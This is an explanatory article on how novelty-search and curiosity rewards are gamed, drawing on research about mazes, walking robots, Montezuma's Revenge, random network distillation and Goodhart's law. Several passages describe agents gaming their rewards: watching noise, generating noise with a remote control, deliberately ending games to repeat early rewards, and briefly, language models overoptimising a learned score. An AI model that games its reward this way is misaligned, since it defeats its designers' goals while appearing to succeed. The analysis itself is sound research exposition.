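# How novelty and curiosity objectives get gamed

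## What novelty and curiosity objectives reward, and what they stand for

Novelty and curiosity objectives reward a learning system during training for doing something new or for meeting something it cannot yet predict. Researchers use them when a reward for the task itself gives too little guidance or misleads the system. The idea developed in two fields. In evolutionary computation, a computer copies, mutates and selects candidate solutions over many generations, and *novelty search* selects the candidates that behave least like earlier ones. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and curiosity is an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent computes from its own experience.

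Novelty and curiosity objectives are proxies, measurable quantities that people optimise in place of the goal they care about. A system games a proxy when it scores high on it without advancing that goal, whether or not it intends to. Researchers disagree about whether these objectives avoid gaming or are just gamed in a different way. The answer depends on what the objectives measure and what those measurements are supposed to stand for.

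### Where a task reward fails

A reinforcement learning agent takes actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to increase its expected total reward. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) lists sparse and deceptive rewards among the field's persistent difficulties.

Rewards are sparse when an agent rarely receives them. The usual example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player moves through a network of rooms, collecting keys and avoiding enemies. Even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) noted in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that learning algorithms often failed to find even a single positive reward in this and a handful of similar games. An agent that starts by acting at random and never finds a reward has nothing to learn from.

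Deceptive rewards may be plentiful, but they lead a search to a dead end. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares them to a Chinese finger trap, which people instinctively try to escape by pulling their fingers apart when they need to push them together. The paper's main test case is a simulated robot in a maze. If each robot is scored by how close it ends to the goal in a straight line, a cul-de-sac just across a wall from the goal scores better than the first half of the long corridor that leads there, so selection fills the population with robots that end up in the cul-de-sac. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, by the same pair, argues more generally that the more ambitious the objective, the less its gradient (the direction in which the score improves) helps the search reach it, because nobody can sensibly score a half-built solution without already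 knowing the route.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley first described novelty search in 2008. It replaces the score for progress with a score for difference.

In each generation, the computer runs every candidate, for instance by letting a small neural network steer the robot through the maze for a fixed time. It then summarises each run as a list of numbers called a *behaviour descriptor*. Lehman and Stanley used only the robot's final position, so two robots that take different routes to the same final position count as identical. The computer compares each descriptor with those of the current population and of an *archive* of past behaviours. The candidates that differ most become the parents of the next generation, and some candidates enter the archive. The goal affects none of these steps, and the experimenter checks whether a robot has reached it only to know when to stop.

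The score is the average distance to the nearest neighbours:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $x$ is the new behaviour, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$ are the $k$ behaviours closest to it in the population and archive together, and dist is the experimenter's chosen measure of difference. A high score means that $x$ lies in a sparse region, where few earlier candidates have ended up.

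Suppose, as an invented example, that the maze is a single corridor, so that one number describes where a robot stopped, and that $k$ is 3. Earlier robots stopped at 2, 3, 5 and 30. A new robot that stops at 4 has its three nearest neighbours at distances 1, 1 and 2, and scores about 1.3. One that stops at 18 has them at distances 12, 13 and 15, and scores about 13.3. It reproduces, and some of its offspring stop at 17 and 20. A robot that now stops at 19 has neighbours at distances 1, 1 and 2, so it scores only about 1.3, although it has gone further than most. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) lists the usual maze settings, in which $k$ is 15 and a behaviour at first needs a score of 6 to enter the archive. With that threshold, the robot at 18 would have entered the archive, but the robot at 4 would not.

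The archive records behaviours the search has already found. Without it, a population could leave a region and later be rewarded as fully novel for returning. Lehman and Stanley added every behaviour above a novelty threshold, whereas the method in *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) adds a set number of candidates in each generation. According to *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020), some researchers add candidates at random. The archive can also be limited in size. In Lehman and Stanley's harder maze, keeping only the latest 250 entries worked about as well as letting the archive grow.

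The choice of descriptor matters because it determines what counts as different. Lehman and Stanley say that the experimenter must fit the novelty measure to the domain, just as with an ordinary objective. Final position suits a maze, where the goal is to reach a place, but it would be a poor descriptor for a robot that ought to learn to wave. So although novelty search has no goal of its own, it still depends on someone's judgement about which differences matter.

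### Curiosity rewards

Reinforcement learning researchers usually keep the task reward and add to it. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total reward at time $t$ as

$$r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta\, r_t^{i}$$

where $r_t^{e}$ is the extrinsic reward, which comes from the environment, $r_t^{i}$ is the intrinsic reward, and $\beta$ is a weight that the experimenter sets. With $\beta$ at zero the agent follows the task alone. Burda and colleagues also ran agents on the intrinsic reward with no task reward at all. The weight is awkward to choose because the size of an intrinsic reward varies between environments and over the course of training, so Burda and colleagues divided theirs by a running estimate of the spread of intrinsic returns.

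The methods differ in how they define $r_t^{i}$. One simple method counts visits. If $n(s)$ is the number of times the agent has visited state $s$, the reward can be $1/n(s)$ or $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$. On the hundredth visit, the first is 0.01 and the second is 0.1. Counting works in a small world with a finite list of states. In a video game, almost every screen differs from every other by at least a few pixels, so most states occur at most once and raw counts can't separate new states from familiar ones. Pseudo-counts instead estimate how densely the agent has sampled the neighbourhood of a state, so a screen that resembles many earlier ones counts as partly visited.

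Another family of methods rewards *prediction error*. The agent trains a *world model* to predict the next observation from the current one and the chosen action, and the reward is the gap between the prediction and the actual observation. As the agent gathers similar experience, the model improves and the reward falls. Some versions measure the gap on learned features of the observation instead of raw pixels.

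Anyone who builds an agent has to choose between measuring novelty as distance and measuring it as prediction error, and the two can disagree completely. In an example from Canaan, Menzel and colleagues (2018), *Towards Game-based Metrics for Computational Co-Creativity*, an observer has seen the points (0,0), (1,1), (2,4) and (3,9), and then sees (10,100). By distance the new point is very novel, since it is more than 90 units from its nearest neighbour. By prediction error it is not novel at all to a model that has fitted the curve $y = x^2$, because the model predicts it exactly. Canaan and colleagues add that the distinction is only a teaching device, since a distance can be recast as a simple model and a model as a complicated distance.

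Burda and colleagues identify four causes of prediction error: the model has seen too few similar examples, the outcome is random, the model lacks necessary information or is too simple for what it has to predict, or training failed to find a good model that was available. Uncertainty that more data can remove is called *reducible* (or epistemic), and uncertainty from randomness, which no amount of data can remove, is called *irreducible* (or aleatoric). A curiosity reward is meant to track the reducible kind, but prediction error combines all four causes into a single number.

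The *noisy-TV problem* is a thought experiment about that mixture. An agent whose reward is the error of its world model is in a building with a television that shows static. Each frame is random, so the error stays high however long the agent watches, while the corridors and rooms become predictable and their reward fades. An agent that maximises this reward ends up in front of the television. Repeated coin flips would have the same effect. Hou and colleagues distinguish the case where the television is already on from the case where the agent produces the noise itself with a remote control. They write the next observation as $g(s',a) + \epsilon$, where $g(s',a)$ follows from the new state $s'$ and the action $a$, and the noise $\epsilon$ is independent of both. The larger $\epsilon$ is, the more the reward measures noise. Canaan and colleagues give a similar example for distance-based novelty,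 a "poem generator" that prints strings of random characters and would score as highly novel on either kind of measure.

*Random network distillation* (RND), the method that Burda and colleagues proposed in 2018, changes the question that the agent has to answer. It uses two neural networks. The target network $f$ starts with random weights and never changes. The predictor $\hat f$ learns, from the observations the agent collects, to copy the target's output. The reward is the copying error on the next observation:

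$$r_t^{i} = \lVert \hat f(o_{t+1}) - f(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The target's outputs don't need to mean anything, because a network tends to make smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data. The predictor's error is therefore a rough measure of how unfamiliar an observation is. Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, varied the share of that other digit, and tested the predictor on new images of it. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose. The predictor could have learned to copy the target on all inputs, which would have removed the novelty signal, but with ordinary training it did not.

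RND's target always gives the same output for the same input, and a predictor of the same design can in principle match it. This deals with two of the four causes of error. The observations can still be random, though, and a screen of static keeps producing images the predictor has not been trained on.

*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) reports that the RND bonus differs widely between states at the start of training, when every state is equally new, and that a further inconsistency hinders deep exploration once the predictor has had many updates. It proposes training the predictor on a random distribution of targets and computing the bonus from statistics of that distribution. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) similarly draws the target's output from a normal distribution. Its analysis assumes that the distributions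 for different states are independent, which may not hold, according to its limitations section, because similar states may get similar distributions.

### Goodhart's law

The general worry about proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after a case in monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, estimated how much money people in Britain would hold at given incomes and interest rates, and the relation looked stable. The Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct controls on bank credit, because it thought it could steer the money supply through interest rates. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down for the broad measure of money that the Bank preferred. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of the breakdown to the new regime, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits with higher interest rates; critics at the time blamed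 lax policy. He was struck that similar relations failed in most developed countries, and almost always worst for the measure that the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

Goodhart put the observation in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. As Goodhart (2006) words it, a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once somebody uses it to control something. The popular version comes from Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropological study of audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, quote that sentence and point out that training a deep learning model means making a measure the target.

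Curiosity objectives rely on unfamiliar observations usually teaching an agent something, while novelty search relies on unusual behaviours often leading to useful ones. These patterns may not hold when the objectives are gamed. The underlying goals also differ, since curiosity is meant to promote learning and novelty search is meant to find useful behaviours.

### Four things the reward might stand for

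The simplest goal is *coverage*, meaning that the agent should see as much of its environment as possible. In Montezuma's Revenge, one can measure coverage by counting the rooms the agent finds. The first level has 24, and the best agent that Burda and colleagues trained often found 22.

A different aim is a *better world model*, one that predicts the agent's surroundings more accurately. An agent may walk through every room without learning how the doors work. Hou and colleagues apply this standard when they object that an agent stuck on noise spends its time on observations that do not improve its model.

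Lehman and Stanley describe novelty as a proxy for *stepping stones*, behaviours that do not solve the problem but from which a solution can evolve. A two-legged robot that falls in an unusual way may be closer to walking than one that falls a long way forward. Stepping stones are hard to measure because nobody knows which behaviours qualify until a search has succeeded, and perhaps not even then.

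Finally, the extrinsic reward is meant to capture *task success*, but it may do so badly. Burda and colleagues let the intrinsic reward carry over past "game over" into the next game, but they did not do this for the score, because an agent could then collect an early reward, end the game on purpose and repeat this without limit. A curiosity reward is thus often added to a task reward that can itself be gamed.

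An agent can explore widely without scoring well. When Burda and colleagues trained agents with no task reward, one run reached 21 rooms, but the game scores were not consistently high, because an agent has no reason to keep repeating a scoring action once it has become familiar. When they restored the task reward, letting the intrinsic reward carry over between games increased the number of rooms found but left the average score much the same, so it was an improvement only if the aim was exploration.

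Canaan and colleagues use a mining probe to illustrate the same distinction between improving a world model and succeeding at a task. The probe expects plenty of ore in one region and little in another, visits both, and finds that it was wrong about each. The two visits may improve its model equally, but the probe finds ore only in the second region.

An agent that stays in front of a television showing static looks like an obvious failure, and it has stopped exploring if coverage means the number of rooms visited. But if coverage means the number of distinct images seen, watching static works very well.

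## The view that searching for novelty avoids the failures of fixed goals

Lehman and Stanley argue that pursuing a fixed goal often prevents a search from reaching it, and that a search for novelty cannot fail in this way. When an evolutionary search gets stuck, researchers tend to blame the algorithm and look for a better one, but Lehman and Stanley blame the goal. If the score used to measure progress leads to a dead end, an algorithm that is better at raising the score will reach the dead end sooner.

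### How a goal can block the way to itself

Most measures of progress assume that a candidate resembling the goal is on its way there. Lehman and Stanley call this a fallacy in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*. Humans look very little like their flatworm ancestors, so a breeder who wanted humans and kept the most human-looking flatworm in each generation would probably have produced an unusual flatworm instead of a human.

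They call a problem deceptive when a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the score does not reach the goal in a reasonable time. They admit the definition is loose, and it nearly makes "deceptive" mean "unsolved". The argument therefore depends on cases where the trap is visible, such as the cul-de-sac next to the goal.

Researchers already had ways to deal with misleading scores. Some methods keep the population varied by making similar candidates compete mainly with each other, and some score candidates on several goals at once. Lehman and Stanley object that these methods are still guided by the goal, so a misleading enough score defeats them too. Other methods train candidates on a series of easier tasks, but this requires someone to know the intermediate steps, such as those between falling over and walking.

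Their most vivid evidence is Picbreeder, a website where people evolve pictures by picking the ones they like and then publish them for others to continue. Users have evolved recognisable faces, cars and butterflies, and in most cases the immediate ancestors of these pictures did not look like the final object. Users who set out to evolve a particular object often failed. Woolley and Stanley later set some of the finished pictures as explicit targets, and the same algorithm could not effectively evolve them again. That comparison is a little lopsided, because the targets were pictures that users had already found without having to aim for them.

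### Why the search need not wander forever

Lehman and Stanley argue that a search without a goal need not drift through endless possibilities, because there are far fewer possible behaviours than possible genomes. A neural network can have any number of connections with any weights, but the robot it steers has to stop somewhere in the maze, and all networks that steer it into the same corner count as one behaviour. Walls and physics limit the possible behaviours further. The argument applies only where such limits exist, and they name pattern classification as a task that lacks them. Novelty search also lost most of its advantage when they opened the maze's outer wall.

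A two-legged robot can fall over in only so many ways, and once novelty search has recorded them, only a robot that stays up for a while earns a high score. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley's first paper on the method, applies the same reasoning to checkers. Beginner programs always lose badly to a world-class opponent, so scoring them on winning doesn't distinguish between them. Novelty search would reward each new way of losing until it ran out of them and found a way to win. This was a thought experiment, and there are so many ways to lose at checkers that running out of them could take a very long time.

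The order from simple to complex comes partly from the algorithm Lehman and Stanley used, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies). NEAT starts with very small neural networks and adds nodes and connections by mutation, so behaviours that need a large network can only appear late. They think chaotic behaviour usually needs a lot of structure, which would keep it out of the early search. If so, this protection comes from NEAT, and a novelty search that starts from large random networks would not have it. But the maze result does not seem to depend on this protection. Lehman and Stanley report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009 with random initial network structures and a different evolutionary algorithm, and that selection for novelty alone still found solutions fastest.

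The last step bears on Goodhart's law. A progress score estimates how near a candidate is to the goal, and strong selection favours candidates that benefit from errors in the estimate. A novelty score directly measures how far a behaviour lies from the recorded ones, so a robot with a high score really has stopped somewhere new. A population also can't settle on one high-scoring behaviour, because that behaviour's score drops as soon as others copy it.

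Critics reply that novelty is then another objective. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley answer that an objective, in their field, describes a region of the search space where the search should go, whereas novelty favours no region and depends on what came before. That distinction is fair, and it rules out the ordinary kind of dead end, but it defends the novelty score only as a measure of difference. Lehman and Stanley also want novelty to lead to stepping stones, and a truly new behaviour can lead nowhere.

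### The maze experiment

In the 2011 experiments, a neural network steered a simulated robot through one of two walled mazes. Six sensors measured the distance to obstacles, and four indicated the direction of the goal. Each run had a population of 250 and allowed up to 250,000 evaluations. A robot solved the maze if it stopped within five units of the goal. Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT with identical settings and changed only the selection score. One version scored robots by how close to the goal they stopped, another scored them by the novelty of their final position, and a control assigned random scores. Each version ran 40 times on each maze.

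| Selection by | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of final position | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random score | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Novelty search solved the medium maze in about 18,000 evaluations on average, while the goal-based search needed about 56,000. On the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. This is the paper's best evidence for deception, because it means closeness to the goal gave the search no useful information.

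Lehman and Stanley designed that maze to be deceptive, so it cannot show how common deception is. Scoring by walking distance through the corridors would also have removed the trap. An experimenter who can see the whole maze could compute that distance, but Lehman and Stanley's claim is about ambitious problems where nobody can see the whole search space.

Lehman and Stanley dealt with part of this worry in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* by generating 360 random mazes and running each method ten times on each. This time they evolved small programs made of instructions such as "turn left" and "if there is a wall ahead". Novelty search solved significantly more of the mazes than either alternative and gained more from extra generations. Its success rate still fell as the mazes grew harder, and no method reliably solved more than a few of those with a shortest path over 80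 steps. Lehman and Stanley take this to mean that, beyond some level of difficulty, aiming for any specific goal from a random start may be futile, whichever score one uses.

### The walking experiment

The second test was a simulated two-legged robot, which had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Its controller's only inputs were whether each foot was touching the ground. Such robots are hard to evolve because nearly all early controllers fall over, and one that swings its legs rhythmically but falls gets no credit for the rhythm.

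The goal-based search selected for squared distance from the start. The descriptor for novelty search recorded the robot's displacement once per second, so two robots with different gaits could count as different even if they ended in the same place. Each method had 50 runs with a population of 500.

The best controllers from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for goal-based search. The longest walk was 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with goal-based search. Only three of the 50 goal-based runs produced a robot that walked more than four metres. The robot found a rhythmic gait in 80% of the novelty runs, while over 40% of the goal-based runs ended with gaits of fewer than four steps. Distances also varied much more between novelty runs, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres compared with 1.04 for goal-based runs.

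Lehman and Stanley's novelty score tended to favour walking further, even though distance was not an explicit goal. They squared the displacements in the descriptor to match the goal-based score. Robots that stop at 1 and 2 metres therefore get the values 1 and 4, which are 3 apart, while robots that stop at 5 and 6 metres get 25 and 36, which are 11 apart. The same one-metre difference adds more to the novelty score further out. The paper has no run with unsquared displacements, so it doesn't show how much this mattered.

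Lehman and Stanley themselves warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general. It does not reward refining a solution it has found, so they suggest using a goal-based search for that. They also suggest counting a behaviour's novelty only if it meets minimal criteria. Their results have a parallel in curiosity research, where agents can make progress in some video games without any task reward.

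### Does novelty search keep populations evolvable?

A later claim concerns the population's evolvability. A genome is *evolvable* if its mutated offspring behave in many different ways, and a population of such genomes should adapt more easily when given a task. Novelty search might not keep producing them, however. Evolvable genomes have an advantage at first because their offspring reach parts of the maze that no robot has visited, but that advantage might disappear once robots have visited every part.

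Doncieux and colleagues, in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, tested what happens after that point. They divided the space of behaviours into a grid, generated thousands of extra offspring from the genomes in each population, and computed

$$R = \frac{n_r}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of cells in the grid and $n_r$ the number that at least one offspring reached. A second measure captured how evenly the offspring were spread over the cells they reached.

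The experiments used three tasks: the hard maze, a robot arm that pushes a ball, and a toy problem with two genes. The toy problem shows why genomes with the same behaviour can differ in evolvability. The behaviour is a sine wave of the first gene, ranging from −5 to 5, and the second gene sets its wavelength. When the second gene is 5, the wave repeats every 2 units, so a mutation of 1 unit in the first gene can move the behaviour from one extreme to the other. When the second gene is −5, the wave repeats every 20 units, and the same mutation changes the behaviour by at most about 1.6.

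Doncieux and colleagues compared five selection methods over 1,000 generations, with 100 runs each on the toy problem and 20 on the other problems. Two were versions of novelty search that filled the archive differently. The other three selected for closeness to a goal, selected at random, or rewarded behaviours outside the area already explored. Both versions of novelty search reached high evolvability and kept it. Rewarding behaviours outside the explored area sometimes raised evolvability early on and then lowered it, because once robots reached the edge, genomes whose offspring stayed there did best.

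Their proposed explanation is that novelty search keeps the population moving. As individuals gather in one area, their novelty falls and selection favours offspring that land somewhere else, including in places the search left long ago. Consistent with this, individuals in the novelty runs were young and behaved very differently from their parents. To test the cause, the researchers stopped some runs in the maze and arm tasks, replaced the population with random genomes, and continued with the stored behaviours frozen. Evolvability stayed low, but it recovered quickly in control runs, where the stored behaviours kept changing.

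Other studies had found the opposite, that novelty search produced less evolvable populations than goal-based search. One, by Lehman and Stanley themselves, used a walking robot, and another used mazes with narrow corridors. Doncieux and colleagues suspect that the solutions in these tasks are too fragile. If nearly every mutation of a walking robot makes it fall, its offspring cannot jump from one novel behaviour to another, and a good walker may drop out of the population before it has enough offspring. Doncieux and colleagues did not test this explanation, so "inevitable" in their title is too strong.

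Gašperov and Đurasević (2023), in *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search*, studied the mapping from genomes to behaviours, which they call the behaviour landscape. They simplified novelty search to a walk in which a single parent has 30 mutated children and the next parent is picked at random from the most novel fraction of them. By changing that fraction, they could vary selection from always taking the most novel child to taking any child. The task was to move a block on a table with a simulated robot arm, and the descriptor was the block's final position.

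After 50 steps, evolvability was higher where selection for novelty was stronger (rank correlation 0.71). It decayed when selection was random, but even weak selection for novelty preserved it. This supports the claim of Doncieux and colleagues, although the evidence comes from one task and a very simplified search.

In the same paper, Gašperov and Đurasević call the measure used by Doncieux and colleagues "highly myopic" because it counts only the first generation of offspring. Two genomes can have equally varied children even if only one genome's children can go on to reach new regions. Gašperov and Đurasević also describe "dissimila", genomes that behave very differently from their offspring, which all behave much alike. An example would be a walking robot whose mutants all fall in the same way. Such a genome is likely to be selected for its novelty and then produce nothing new. Gašperov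 and Đurasević suspect that dissimila mislead novelty search as dead ends mislead goal-based search. They have not shown this experimentally, but if they are right, novelty search avoids the deception of a fixed goal and is subject to a different kind.

### Who decides what counts as new

All these results depend on a descriptor that a person chose, as Doncieux and colleagues acknowledge for their own measure. If the descriptor were the direction a robot faces at the end, a robot that turned on the spot could produce every possible behaviour without exploring the maze.

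Raisbeck, Allen and Lee's main objection to novelty search, in *Agent Spaces* (2021), is that what the search explores, how much diversity it finds and how well the final agent performs all depend on the beliefs of whoever wrote the descriptor. They think that if researchers fit the descriptor to each problem, as Lehman and Stanley advise, nobody can properly separate what the algorithm contributed from what the researchers already knew.

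Choosing how to describe behaviour is also hard. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls it the "most challenging aspect" of the method. Lehman and Stanley claimed that the effort would lead to solutions that a goal-based search cannot find, but never that novelty search was easier to set up.

Defenders of this view argue that choosing a descriptor commits the researcher to less than choosing a goal does. In a maze, a goal specifies the place to reach and how to score getting nearer to it. Using the final position as the descriptor assumes only that position matters, and the descriptor would be the same wherever in the maze the goal lay.

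Lehman and Stanley also used the hard maze to test how much a poor descriptor slows the search or makes it fail. They laid grids of 24 different sizes over the maze and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. The search could still work with a very crude descriptor, and only four of 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations. With the worst grid, which had just 16 squares, the search took about three times as long as with exact positions.

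Not every crude descriptor worked well. Novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs when the descriptor recorded just each robot's distance from the goal. That descriptor treats all robots at the same distance as identical, even if they are in different corridors, so the search could miss a new corridor because it had already recorded a dead end at that distance. It still did better than the goal-based search, but far worse than the earlier 39 of 40. Choosing a descriptor therefore commits the designer to less than choosing a goal does, but the designer can still choose badly.

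One response is to take the choice away from the person. Raisbeck and colleagues discuss a descriptor that lists the actions an agent takes in a fixed set of states $X$. The distance between agents $a$ and $b$ is then

$$d(a,b) = \sum_{s \in X} w_s \, d_{\mathcal{A}}\big(a(s), b(s)\big)$$

where $a(s)$ is the action that $a$ takes in state $s$, $d_{\mathcal{A}}$ measures how different two actions are, and $w_s$ is the weight of that state. This works for any task, but somebody still has to choose the states and the weights. Raisbeck and colleagues add that two agents may differ only in a state that neither of them ever visits, and then it makes little sense to call them different.

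Recording more does not solve the problem either. In *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search* (2022), two novelty-based methods explored less when the descriptor was the robot's entire final state, because they could earn novelty from details that had nothing to do with the task. In *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space*, the computer learns the descriptor. The 2022 paper also tests a curiosity-based method that needs no descriptor. It explored well on every task, but the researchers measured this using features they had picked for each task, such as the robot's position in the maze.

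## The view that a novelty or curiosity reward is a proxy like any other

Lehman and Stanley argue that a novelty score measures difference accurately. On the opposing view, even if they are right, novelty is still an ordinary proxy for stepping stones, and surprise for better world models, so an optimiser will find cases where the reward is high and the benefit is missing.

### The kinds of Goodhart effect

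In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four kinds, which often occur together.

*Regressional* effects come from noise. In the simplest model,

$$M = G + X$$

the proxy $M$ is the goal $G$ plus a random error $X$, so anyone who selects for a high $M$ selects partly for a lucky $X$. If $G$ and $X$ are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a candidate with a proxy score of 4 has a goal score of only 2 on average. A higher proxy still predicts a higher goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.

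*Extremal* effects appear when selection pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship between a proxy and its goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so an engineer can't rely on its highest readings to estimate damage.

*Causal* effects occur when someone interferes with the system that links the proxy to the goal. For example, a teacher who changes pupils' grades raises the measure without increasing their knowledge.

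*Adversarial* effects need a second party with its own goals. In the standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

The harm from noise depends on how often it produces extreme values. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the model above and finds only a weak effect when the error is normally distributed. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large goal scores, a higher proxy score goes with a lower goal score among the highest scorers.

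### Noise keeps paying

A single black-or-white pixel shows why prediction error cannot separate noise from novelty. Suppose that a fair coin decides in each frame whether the pixel is white (1) or black (0), and that the world model guesses a number $p$. The expected squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}p^2 = \left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The best guess for the coin pixel is 0.5, which always leaves a squared error of 0.25. If a pixel is always white, with a value of 1, a model that first guesses 0.5 starts with the same error, but the error falls to zero as the model learns. If each frame halves the gap between the guess and 1, the errors are 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0156 and so on, which add up to one third. The coin pixel gives a larger total reward than that in two frames, and a total of 25 in a hundred frames.

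When noise fills the whole screen, its prediction error can far exceed the error from everything else. The agents in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) saw images of 84 by 84 pixels. If a separate fair coin flip set each pixel to 0 or 1, even a perfect model would have a total squared error of 1,764 per frame. A new enemy that covers 8 by 8 pixels can add at most 64. Measuring the error on learned features instead of raw pixels helps only if the features leave out the noise.

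Another common reward is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened next. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* notes that with a perfect model, the expected reward equals the entropy of the outcome. A fair coin yields 1 bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten yields about 0.47, so the agent earns the most reward by tossing the fairest coin it can find. The reward can also stay high when the outcome is fixed but hidden from the agent. The order of a shuffled deck of cards is fixed, for example, but an agent that sees only the backs cannot predict the next card.

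This case resembles $M = G + X$, with the reducible part of the error as the goal and the irreducible part as $X$. Manheim and Garrabrant call a second cause the designer overlooked an *ignored additional cause*, and they count it as regressional if it behaves like ordinary error. $X$ does not behave that way here, because once the agent has learned everything it can, $G$ is zero everywhere and all the remaining reward is $X$, so a higher reward no longer predicts any learning. That looks more like an extremal effect, but the match is loose because the proxy never takes an extreme value. The error on the coin pixel stays at 0.25 while the errors around it fall.

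A television with a remote control adds a causal effect, since the agent itself produces the noise that raises its reward. Similarly, in Manheim and Garrabrant's version of the cobra story, an agent finds and changes a previously constant cause of the metric. Unlike a purely curious agent, however, theirs has goals besides the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against a learned score, uses "adversarial" for any policy that actively manipulates the proxy. An agent with a remote control would fit that wording, although the term is meant for far more capable systems.

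### Irrelevant differences swamp useful ones

Distance-based novelty has a different weakness, which is that irrelevant numbers in a behaviour descriptor can outweigh a useful one. Suppose a descriptor contains one useful number, such as how far a robot walked, and 100 irrelevant ones, such as its joint angles at various moments. All lie between 0 and 1, and the irrelevant ones are independent and uniformly random. For each irrelevant number, the squared difference between two behaviours averages 1/6, with a variance of 7/180. The sum of all 100 squared differences averages about 16.7, with a standard deviation of about 2. The useful number can add at most 1, and only if one robot stood still and the other walked as far as possible.

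If one new robot walks the full distance and another stands still, the walker is on average further from an archived robot that also stood still. But random variation in the irrelevant numbers puts the stationary robot further away about 35% of the time. A more ordinary improvement of 0.3 adds only 0.09 to the squared distance, and the stationary robot is then further away about 49% of the time.

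Novelty search averages over several neighbours, which reduces the effect of chance. With 15 neighbours, all stationary and otherwise random, the full-distance walker loses to the stationary robot only about 21% of the time, but the robot that improved by 0.3 still loses about 47% of the time.

The case with 100 irrelevant numbers is the closest match to a regressional effect. Those numbers act as an ignored additional cause, and their sum is close to normal because it has many independent terms. The useful number accounts for about 1% of the variation in squared distance, so selection mostly rewards luck but does not work against the useful number. The search is therefore slow and can fail if the budget is limited. The match is weaker when the irrelevant numbers are heritable. If offspring inherit odd postures, the population can spread through increasingly odd ones over generations, which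 independent noise would not cause.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes a similar problem in language models. A learned score may give credit for length because good answers are often long, and optimising the score then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper classes this as a causal effect but predicts that it will look regressional in experiments.

The obvious remedy is a shorter descriptor, though one that is too crude can hide new behaviours, as Lehman and Stanley's distance-only descriptor did. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes novelty search as tending to spread evenly over whatever space the designer provides, so each irrelevant number in a long descriptor adds to the space it has to search. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) names vast behaviour spaces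 and dimensions unrelated to the task as known causes of poor results, and adds a task score to compensate.

### Erratic controllers

A controller can also appear novel because it is unreliable. Suppose a robot's steering doubles any small deviation from its path at every step. A difference in starting position of one millionth of the maze's width grows to about the full width after 20 steps, because $2^{20}$ is about a million. Two trials of the same controller with slightly different starts can therefore end on opposite sides of the maze. The robot has reached both places, but it has not learned to reach either, since it probably couldn't do so again.

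Suppose the maze is divided into 100 equal areas and the archive covers 60 of them. A reliable controller that reaches a new area earns a high score once, and its exact copies earn little. An erratic controller that stops in a random area has a 40% chance of finding a new one in each trial, and so does each of its copies. Out of ten copies, about four will look novel, although none can do anything the parent couldn't.

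In a simulation without randomness, each controller always ends in the same place, but the offspring of an erratic one still scatter because small mutations act like small disturbances. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* treats widely scattered offspring as a sign of evolvability, but the scatter might come from a flexible design or an erratic one, and counting the areas the offspring reach doesn't distinguish the two. The counts also don't show that novelty search favours erratic controllers, because they compare different genomes, not repeated trials of one controller. Running each controller several times from slightly different starts would test more directly for erratic behaviour.

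Lehman and Stanley expected chaotic behaviour to need large networks, which would keep it out of the early search. This seems doubtful in general because the doubling rule is very simple, though a small network that steers a wheeled robot may not easily produce such a rule.

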